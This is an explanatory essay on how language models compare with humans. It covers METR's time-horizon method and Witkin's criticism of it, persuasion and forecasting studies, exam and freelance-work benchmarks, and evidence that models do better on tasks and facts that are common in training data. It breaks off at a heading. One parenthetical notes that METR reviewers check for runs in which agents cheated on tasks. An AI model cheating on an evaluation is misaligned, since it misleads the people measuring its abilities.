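# Which tasks language models match human performance on, and what limits that range

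## What "human-level" means and how it is measured

By 2026 the strongest large language models can finish some programming jobs that take a skilled professional a full working day, but they still occasionally fail jobs that take a minute or two. People often describe models as "human-level" at one thing and not yet at another. The term leaves out which people the models were compared with and under what conditions, and changing either can reverse the judgment.

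A model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and public code, and have it predict what comes next at every point. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text that actually came next slightly more probable. Rules of grammar and facts about programming languages end up in the parameters because they improve the predictions, without anyone writing them in.

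Learning to predict text does not fully prepare a model to complete tasks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic test called a checker, which might run unit tests on code or verify a proof. A task, its simulated setting and its checker together form an environment, where a model can make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of them.

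Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. Text outside the window affects what the model writes next only through what the model learned in training. When there is more code than fits in the window, the model must work from excerpts, notes or summaries.

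On its own, a model only returns text. An agent is a model that acts in a loop: it writes a command, software executes the command, the result goes back into the context window, and the model writes the next command based on it. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, or in some sources the harness. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, moved its tests from one software framework to another and found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher on the same tasks under the old framework. Three other models showed no clear difference.

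### Which people, how much time, how often

Human-level performance on a task means doing it as well as a stated group of people under stated conditions. The human baseline is those people's measured result or working time, and it varies greatly with who they are. David Rein, a researcher at METR, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior perhaps 15 to 30. METR leaves out people chosen at random, who would be slower still, because they don't do this work in real life.

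Knowing the particular project matters even more than general skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared how long it took outside contractors and METR's own maintainers to resolve five real issues in METR's internal code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, a gap too large to dismiss even with such a tiny sample. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on that issue over six attempts, on a scale where 0.75 means that a reviewer would accept the fix despite small flaws. This could defensibly be counted as success on a 5-minute task or an 81-minute one, a 16-fold difference. Across all five issues, the models' results matched their record on other tasks if task length was based on contractor time, but were worse than that record if it was based on maintainer time.

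Whether a model counts as human-level also depends on how much time people are given. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR uses, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the pass mark for models is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. People with a month would presumably have set a higher mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer METR measure that makes this dependence explicit. It is called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person buy the same amount of improvement. The agent is better value until spending reaches that level, after which the person is. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best of them could be called better than human on budgets below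 $3,300 and worse on larger ones.

Whether a model counts as human-level also depends on how often it must succeed. One success in ten attempts is close to useless unless someone can easily pick out the good one. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models finish 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they finish half the time. In a note on the limits of METR's measurements, Thomas Kwa sets the required success rate for certain critical and hard-to-check tasks at 98% or higher (METR, 2026).

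### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues proposed a single scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability (50% unless stated). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its current figures, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

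The procedure starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170. Sixty-six are single steps that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from sample files and write a script that applies them. The last seven are the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. A program scores every attempt. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

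Next, METR times people doing the tasks. For HCAST, it used contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. METR's own staff did the tasks that take only a few seconds. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times only, which one very slow person distorts less than they would an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks with no usable human time, METR's researchers estimated one.

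Filan raised a good objection to timing only the people who succeed at a task. Someone who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may need no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation is surely harder. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, but still fail at errands with several steps, and METR intends task length to capture what they lack there. A time horizon therefore measures how long a task takes a qualified person, regardless of how rare the qualification is.

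Then the models run. Each one, in its scaffold, attempts each task about eight times, and METR turns the scores into passes and failures, using a threshold that represents human performance. (Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated.) For each model METR fits a curve:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the logarithm has base 2, the difference in the bracket is the number of doublings between t and h. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in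 a large family of similar ones.

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 289 minutes on the original suite, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes at 80%. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The two horizons are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.42, about 0.41. (METR uses natural logarithms, which give 0.58 for the same slope.) A 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, is 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so x is about −0.7 and the predicted success rate is about 33%.

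That slope is shallow, because each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only a third. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails one in five half-hour tasks and finishes one in three 16-hour tasks. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. According to Kwa's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no broken tasks.

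Much of a model's 50% success rate at its time horizon reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't, rather than even odds on every task. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Since tasks of the same length can fall into either group, something other than length separates the tasks the model can do from those it can't.

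The most quoted result is Kwa and colleagues' finding that the horizon of leading models, plotted by release date, doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. On that suite, the doubling time is 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024.

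### Why the long end is weak

Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes (estimate 289) to 170–729 minutes (estimate 320), though its upper end is still about four times its lower end. Mid-length tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing.

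The estimates are more uncertain for later models, because fixing the position of the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and later models fail fewer of them. METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

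The estimate also depends on modelling choices that sound trivial. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own assumptions, took Opus 4.6's results and changed them so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This is a strictly better record. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and a few odd failures on very easy tasks force it to be shallow, which pushes the 50% point out to the right. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of RE-Bench problems at which it excels. And in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. (The Opus 4.5 figures in the worked example predate that correction, so its true slope is probably a little steeper.)

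Human times are noisy too. METR's analysis puts 80% of individual timings within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. This noise widens the intervals, and it probably also makes the longest horizons too high, because the tasks ranked as longest are there partly because their lengths were overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

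METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its task suite can show that a model has reached that range but can't rank the models within it.

### Witkin's criticism

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that the measure cannot be fixed. His objections differ in kind and deserve different answers.

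Witkin first objects that the tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores them, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. METR concedes this. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for "messiness", and no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that success rates on the messier half were lower but rose at a similar pace. I would not rely heavily on that, since even the messy tasks had automatic scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing from companies' internal data that the horizons greatly overstate what models do in real research. METR's results of November 2026 also address this gap.

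Scores may also be affected by contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in the training data. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite against the risk ratings in the HCAST paper. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consisted of tasks that were themselves public. METR's later analysis partly addresses this concern. It lists public statements and solutions for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite, and leaving out all the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. But METR's count is well below what Witkin's family ratings suggest, so its test could miss solutions posted elsewhere on the web.

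Witkin criticizes the human times most. METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that the original suite had about three successful timings per task. The contractors were paid $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus. METR's annotations of 50 recordings show contractors spending over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. The maintainers were also 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Witkin concludes that the human times, and therefore the horizons, are inflated, possibly by a lot.

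METR did not comment before the essay appeared, so this account of its position relies on its other writing. METR mostly agrees with the essay on the facts about the comparison group. It writes on its tracker that the times probably overestimate how long an expert needs in day-to-day work, and that readers should take a two-hour task to mean two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. This is a legitimate comparison group as long as readers remember that the times refer to people new to the work.

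Witkin leaves out a bias in the opposite direction that also comes from the pay scheme. According to Kwa and colleagues, the scheme also rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or for giving up and moving on to a more promising task, so averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same problem and describes METR's estimated times as even less reliable than its measured ones. The rules matter so much that the contractors themselves have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours under the formula used for models, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. Either way, a five-hour horizon does not by itself mean that a model has beaten people at five-hour tasks.

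Defenders of the graph usually argue that errors in the human times move every point by the same factor and so don't change the trend. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because a specialist might finish an "eight-hour" task in an hour, while a three-second task can't get much shorter. In that case, the real trend is slower than the published one. His logic is right, but Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length won't change the doubling time much.

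A rough calculation supports Kwa on this. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings. If the human times are exact at the bottom of that range and ten times too long at the top, 8.4 doublings remain over the same years, and the doubling time rises from about seven months to between nine and ten. Growth is then slower, but still exponential and fast. The faster pace since 2024 is much more sensitive to such errors, because it spans fewer doublings and depends on the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. Kwa makes the same point in the note, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

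Witkin also observes that METR's published intervals treat the human times as exact. METR's analysis of March 2026 confirms that its statistical model still leaves out noise in task length, so the intervals are too narrow, even though they are already wide. I would treat an individual model's horizon as accurate only to within a factor of several, and only for the kind of task a freelancer does, because Kwa reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. The broad trend still holds, as does the finding that longer tasks are, on average, harder for models.

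The average combines very different results, since GPT-5 could always do some two-hour tasks and never do others. Three limits might explain the difference. Models may do well only where their training data included plenty of relevant material. They may fail when a task involves more information than fits in the context window. And they may succeed mainly where simulating or checking the outcome of an attempt takes few resources.

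## Where models match people and where they do not

Language models are now better than champion debaters at changing strangers' minds over text, and the best forecasting programs built on them are about as accurate as professional forecasters. But the best agent fails at about five out of six freelance projects that a paid professional completed. How hard a task is for people explains little of this difference, since very few people could win a debating championship, while hundreds of freelancers do projects like these for a living.

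### METR's nine domains

Kwa and colleagues measured time horizons only on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examines whether other kinds of task follow the same trend. It uses nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR ran no new trials with people.

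Where they had scores for single tasks or difficulty levels, they fitted the same S-shaped curve as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where they had only an overall percentage, which can't determine both the horizon and the slope, they assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, and looked for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score. Where they knew the share of people who succeeded, they divided the human time by that share, so that tasks people often fail count as longer.

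OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer through its screen, shows how this works. People complete about 72% of its tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where’s my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, gives their median time as 112 seconds and the best system's score as 42.5%. Dividing 112 by 0.72 gives an adjusted length of about 155 seconds. If every task had that length, then

0.425 = σ(0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ 155))

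which puts h half a doubling below 155 seconds, at about 110 seconds. The horizon on METR's software tasks was then about 100 minutes, more than fifty times as long.

METR found a similar result in the full data. Horizons for software, science questions and maths contests ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Horizons grew fastest in maths contests, doubling about every three months, and slowest for Tesla's driver-assistance software, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

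Video was the exception, because success rates fell only slightly as videos got much longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers suspected that irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, so they ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which segments of the video matter. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. They think that a question about a long video usually takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. If so, a task gets harder when more steps must all go right, and extra material to look through isn't enough by itself.

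A job's price didn't predict its difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

METR pointed out that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. It therefore expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain. Its sample had almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The individual horizons are out of date. The leading software horizon had grown from about 100 minutes to about 12 hours by February 2026, and Ho expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025. The fifty-fold gap therefore applies to the models of early 2025.

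### Persuasion

The best evidence that models outperform skilled people at a task with no single right answer comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the shift in opinion compared with a control group that chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

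Ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for a £1,000 prize. The models also beat 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the models' average.

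Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters train against the model that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and was still 4.1 points below the models' effect.

When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the model also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive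 effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

The models were better than champion debaters at persuading someone in a typed conversation, but probably no better at choosing what to put in 50 words. The slowed model may even have been slightly worse, because it only tied with the debaters despite averaging 6.4 turns per conversation to their 4.7. Whether the original comparison was fair depends on its purpose. The reason a model wins doesn't matter to a campaign that can use one. But the software blocked pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaign office would have prepared answers ready to send.

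In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these two increases. The ratio of total donations would be smaller.

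Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. All the conversations were between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than a debating champion.

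### Forecasting

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a leading model inside a scaffold that takes it through a long research process. On 5 September 2026, an AI forecaster won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They earned points for how close their predictions were to the outcome and for how long they stayed close.

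AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million finished behind him. One of them, Mantic, beat every human entrant and every bot except the winner, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

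The Cup is weak evidence about the best human forecasters, because entry is open to anyone and the best forecasters may not take part. Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. It then combines each team's forecasts and compares the two teams.

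The bot team scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, where zero means the teams did equally well. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, much too close to zero to show which side is better. The best individuals were still human, but only four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

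A third comparison, in forecasting, is less decisive than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. The results on questions taken from prediction markets are also disputed. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, so a program that copied the price would score better than most of them, and that none demonstrably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests.

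Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection, that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, and it concedes that its own comparisons with models cover only a small sample. Its objection applies to ForecastBench but much less to FutureEval, where the professionals and the bots forecast the same events in the same season.

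de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a useful witness because he changed his mind, although he now works with an AI forecasting firm. In 2025 he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later he judged them close. For questions that resolve within a few months, that looks right. The evidence says very little about forecasts several years ahead, where nobody has had time to score the current systems.

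### Exam questions and mathematics

Exams suit language models because each question has a definite answer and includes all the information a candidate gets. By mid-2025, models were close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. METR could not measure a reliable time horizon for the best models because they did nearly as well on the questions that take people longest as on the quickest ones.

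The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (2025) as a harder test. Specialists in more than a hundred subjects submitted questions, and the organisers generally kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. The exam has 2,500 questions with answers that a program can mark. Models scored very low at first, but selecting questions that models got wrong guaranteed this, so the scores don't show how models compare with people.

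The organisers published no human score for the whole exam, and it isn't obvious how to interpret one. A specialist in classics would get nearly all of the chemistry questions wrong. A model that answered half the questions correctly could score far above any individual but well below a panel with the right specialist for each question. Whether that score is "expert-level" depends on which comparison is used, and the exam provides no basis for choosing one.

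In June 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a more demanding test in mathematics, gave models ten problems that they could not have seen before. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports in Nature that the best model solved six, short of what top mathematicians can do. Using new problems avoids contamination, but ten is a small sample, and the result may soon be out of date because the field is moving quickly. By August, de Neufville was citing models' solutions to important open problems as his reason for taking AI forecasters seriously.

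### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs that people have been paid to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation and game development. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional labour, or about 25 hours per project. An agent gets the whole project and must deliver finished work, which human evaluators compare with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

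*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported an automation rate of 2.5% for the best agent. About eight months later, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 4.17%. Some of the increase may come from stronger scaffolds in the new runs, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes.

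The professional's work counts as 100% by definition, which is a strict standard. A fair human baseline would be the score of a second freelancer given the same brief, who would presumably also fall short of the first one's work on some projects. That score is very unlikely to be as low as 16%.

In other respects the test is easier than real professional work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two similar tests, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents, and concluded that progress on all three should go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are relatively self-contained and well defined, since someone has already worked out what the client wants and written it down. Even a high score therefore wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

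### The comparisons side by side

The comparison with people rests on much less evidence for two kinds of task: navigating unfamiliar interactive worlds and doing physical work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unexplained rules, tests the first most directly. The video game Pokémon Red is a looser example. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps. The forecast reviewed there used a typical ten-year-old as the human standard, which is reasonable but not a measurement. For physical work, METR's driving figures come from Tesla's software, which isn't a language model. They show how quickly one attempt at automating driving has improved, but not what a language model could do with a car or a robot arm.

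| Kind of task | Latest result | Human figure | Date | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and research mathematics | 6 of 10 new First Proof problems (Castelvecchi) | Top mathematicians do better | June 2026 | Yes, but only ten problems, and newer models exist |
| Programming | 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours or more, Claude Mythos Preview (METR) | Working times of skilled contractors | May 2026 | For people new to the code; maintainers are much faster |
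| Expert exam questions | Near the ceiling of GPQA Diamond (METR) | No overall score for Humanity's Last Exam | July 2025 | Poor: the result depends on which experts count |
| Persuasion by text | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Debaters shift opinion by 8.3 points | June 2026 | For typed chats with strangers; the lead vanishes at human speed |
| Forecasting, a few months ahead | Ten best bots 0.26 points behind (Wilson) | Ten professionals, with zero meaning level | Summer 2026 | Yes: same questions, hidden forecasts |
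| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | Pokémon Red finished in about 112,000 steps (*Hurtling through 2026*) | A typical ten-year-old, not measured | May 2026 | Poor: the game is old and widely documented |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 42.5% on OSWorld (Ho) | About 72% | May 2025 | Fair at the time, now out of date |
| Paid remote projects | 16.1% as good as the professional's work (The Decoder) | 100% by definition | Mid-2026 | Strict: a second freelancer would also miss some |
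| Physical work (driving) | Tesla's horizon doubles about every 20 months (METR) | None | July 2025 | No: not a language model |

The length of a task predicts its difficulty within software but is a poor guide across different kinds of task. Ho argues that time horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude depending on the tasks chosen. In his extreme case, a rough calculation applying METR's method to chess gives the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though they could do almost nothing else. He also notes that the language models of 2025 often failed two-minute computer errands but could quickly search texts that most people would need days to read.

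The Remote Labor Index allows a rough version of the same comparison with a newer model. If every project takes the average 25 hours and METR's assumed slope of 0.6 holds, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 4.17% implies a horizon of about 40 minutes on freelance projects. METR's estimate for the same model on software is 12 hours, which is 18 times longer. The calculation is weak evidence, because METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks. A shallower slope, like the one for Claude Opus 4.5, would widen the gap.

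The same arithmetic gives Claude Fable 5 a horizon of 3.7 hours on these projects. The rise in the top score from 2.5% to 16.1% would mean that the horizon doubled 3.4 times in about eight months, or once every ten weeks. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Performance on freelance projects doesn't seem to be stagnating, though better scaffolds may account for part of the gain.

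Ho also asked why people still write their own emails, since most take well under an hour and a model can draft one faster than anyone can type. He went through messages he had received over the previous year, such as ones about a possible job or following up an earlier conversation. The model would often have lacked information that existed only in someone's memory or calendar, or information about what the person wanted. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording in-person conversations would take new infrastructure, and people would have to accept being recorded.

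## Training data: how much a model has seen of the task

METR found models much better at software than at operating a computer, and training data might explain the gap. Programmers publish a great deal of their work, often with the discussion that led to each change, while hardly anyone publishes a record of the clicks it took to file an expense claim. On this view, a model does a task well if its training included plenty of similar material, however hard people find the task. This is difficult to test because common tasks also tend to be easy, so the most useful experiments vary how common a task is while keeping its difficulty about the same.

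### Common and rare facts

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error in predicting text. A fact that appears in a million documents affects the parameters many times, and learning it lowers the average error, while one that appears in only ten documents contributes a few small adjustments among billions, and failing to learn it has little effect on the average.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how strong this effect is in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They ran software over several large text collections to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and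 over 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring human accuracy on a similar set of questions, and people, unlike models, did best on the rarest facts. But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so the result shows only that the answers to rare questions weren't harder to find in the text.

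Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training data, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too.

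Larger models knew more rare facts, but the researchers extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. Gathering more web text wouldn't help much either, because facts that are rare in one collection are usually rare in others. The five collections they examined came from separate efforts, yet the order of the facts by frequency was nearly the same in each, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that models still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge, even though larger models have raised average performance.

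### Common and rare versions of a task

A model has to store each fact separately, but it could in principle learn a procedure once and apply it to every case. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do this, using shift ciphers among other tasks. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) explains that these ciphers suit the test because a larger shift takes more steps to decode, but a shift's size has little to do with how often it appears online. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials use a shift of 1 or Julius Caesar's shift of 3.

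McCoy and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 which shift each message used and showed it an example. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22. A general procedure for counting letters would work for a shift of 2 as well as for 1 and 3, so GPT-4 can't have been relying on one. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

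| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a word from a list of words | Take the first letters | 76% | Take the second letters | 3% |
| Calculating with one number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Putting English into a play language | Pig Latin, with words ending in "-ay" | 39% | An invented version with "-uv" | 13% |

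GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of scrambled ones. Its wrong answers were often fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A year later the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* that most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. On the letter task, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. The gap returned when they made the tasks harder. For example, when every word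 in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

Models from 2026 could presumably do all of these tasks easily. But a test can probably still miss the effect of frequency if the model scores near 100% on both versions. The effect would then show up only in the amount of work the model does, or on harder problems.

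### Unfamiliar programming languages

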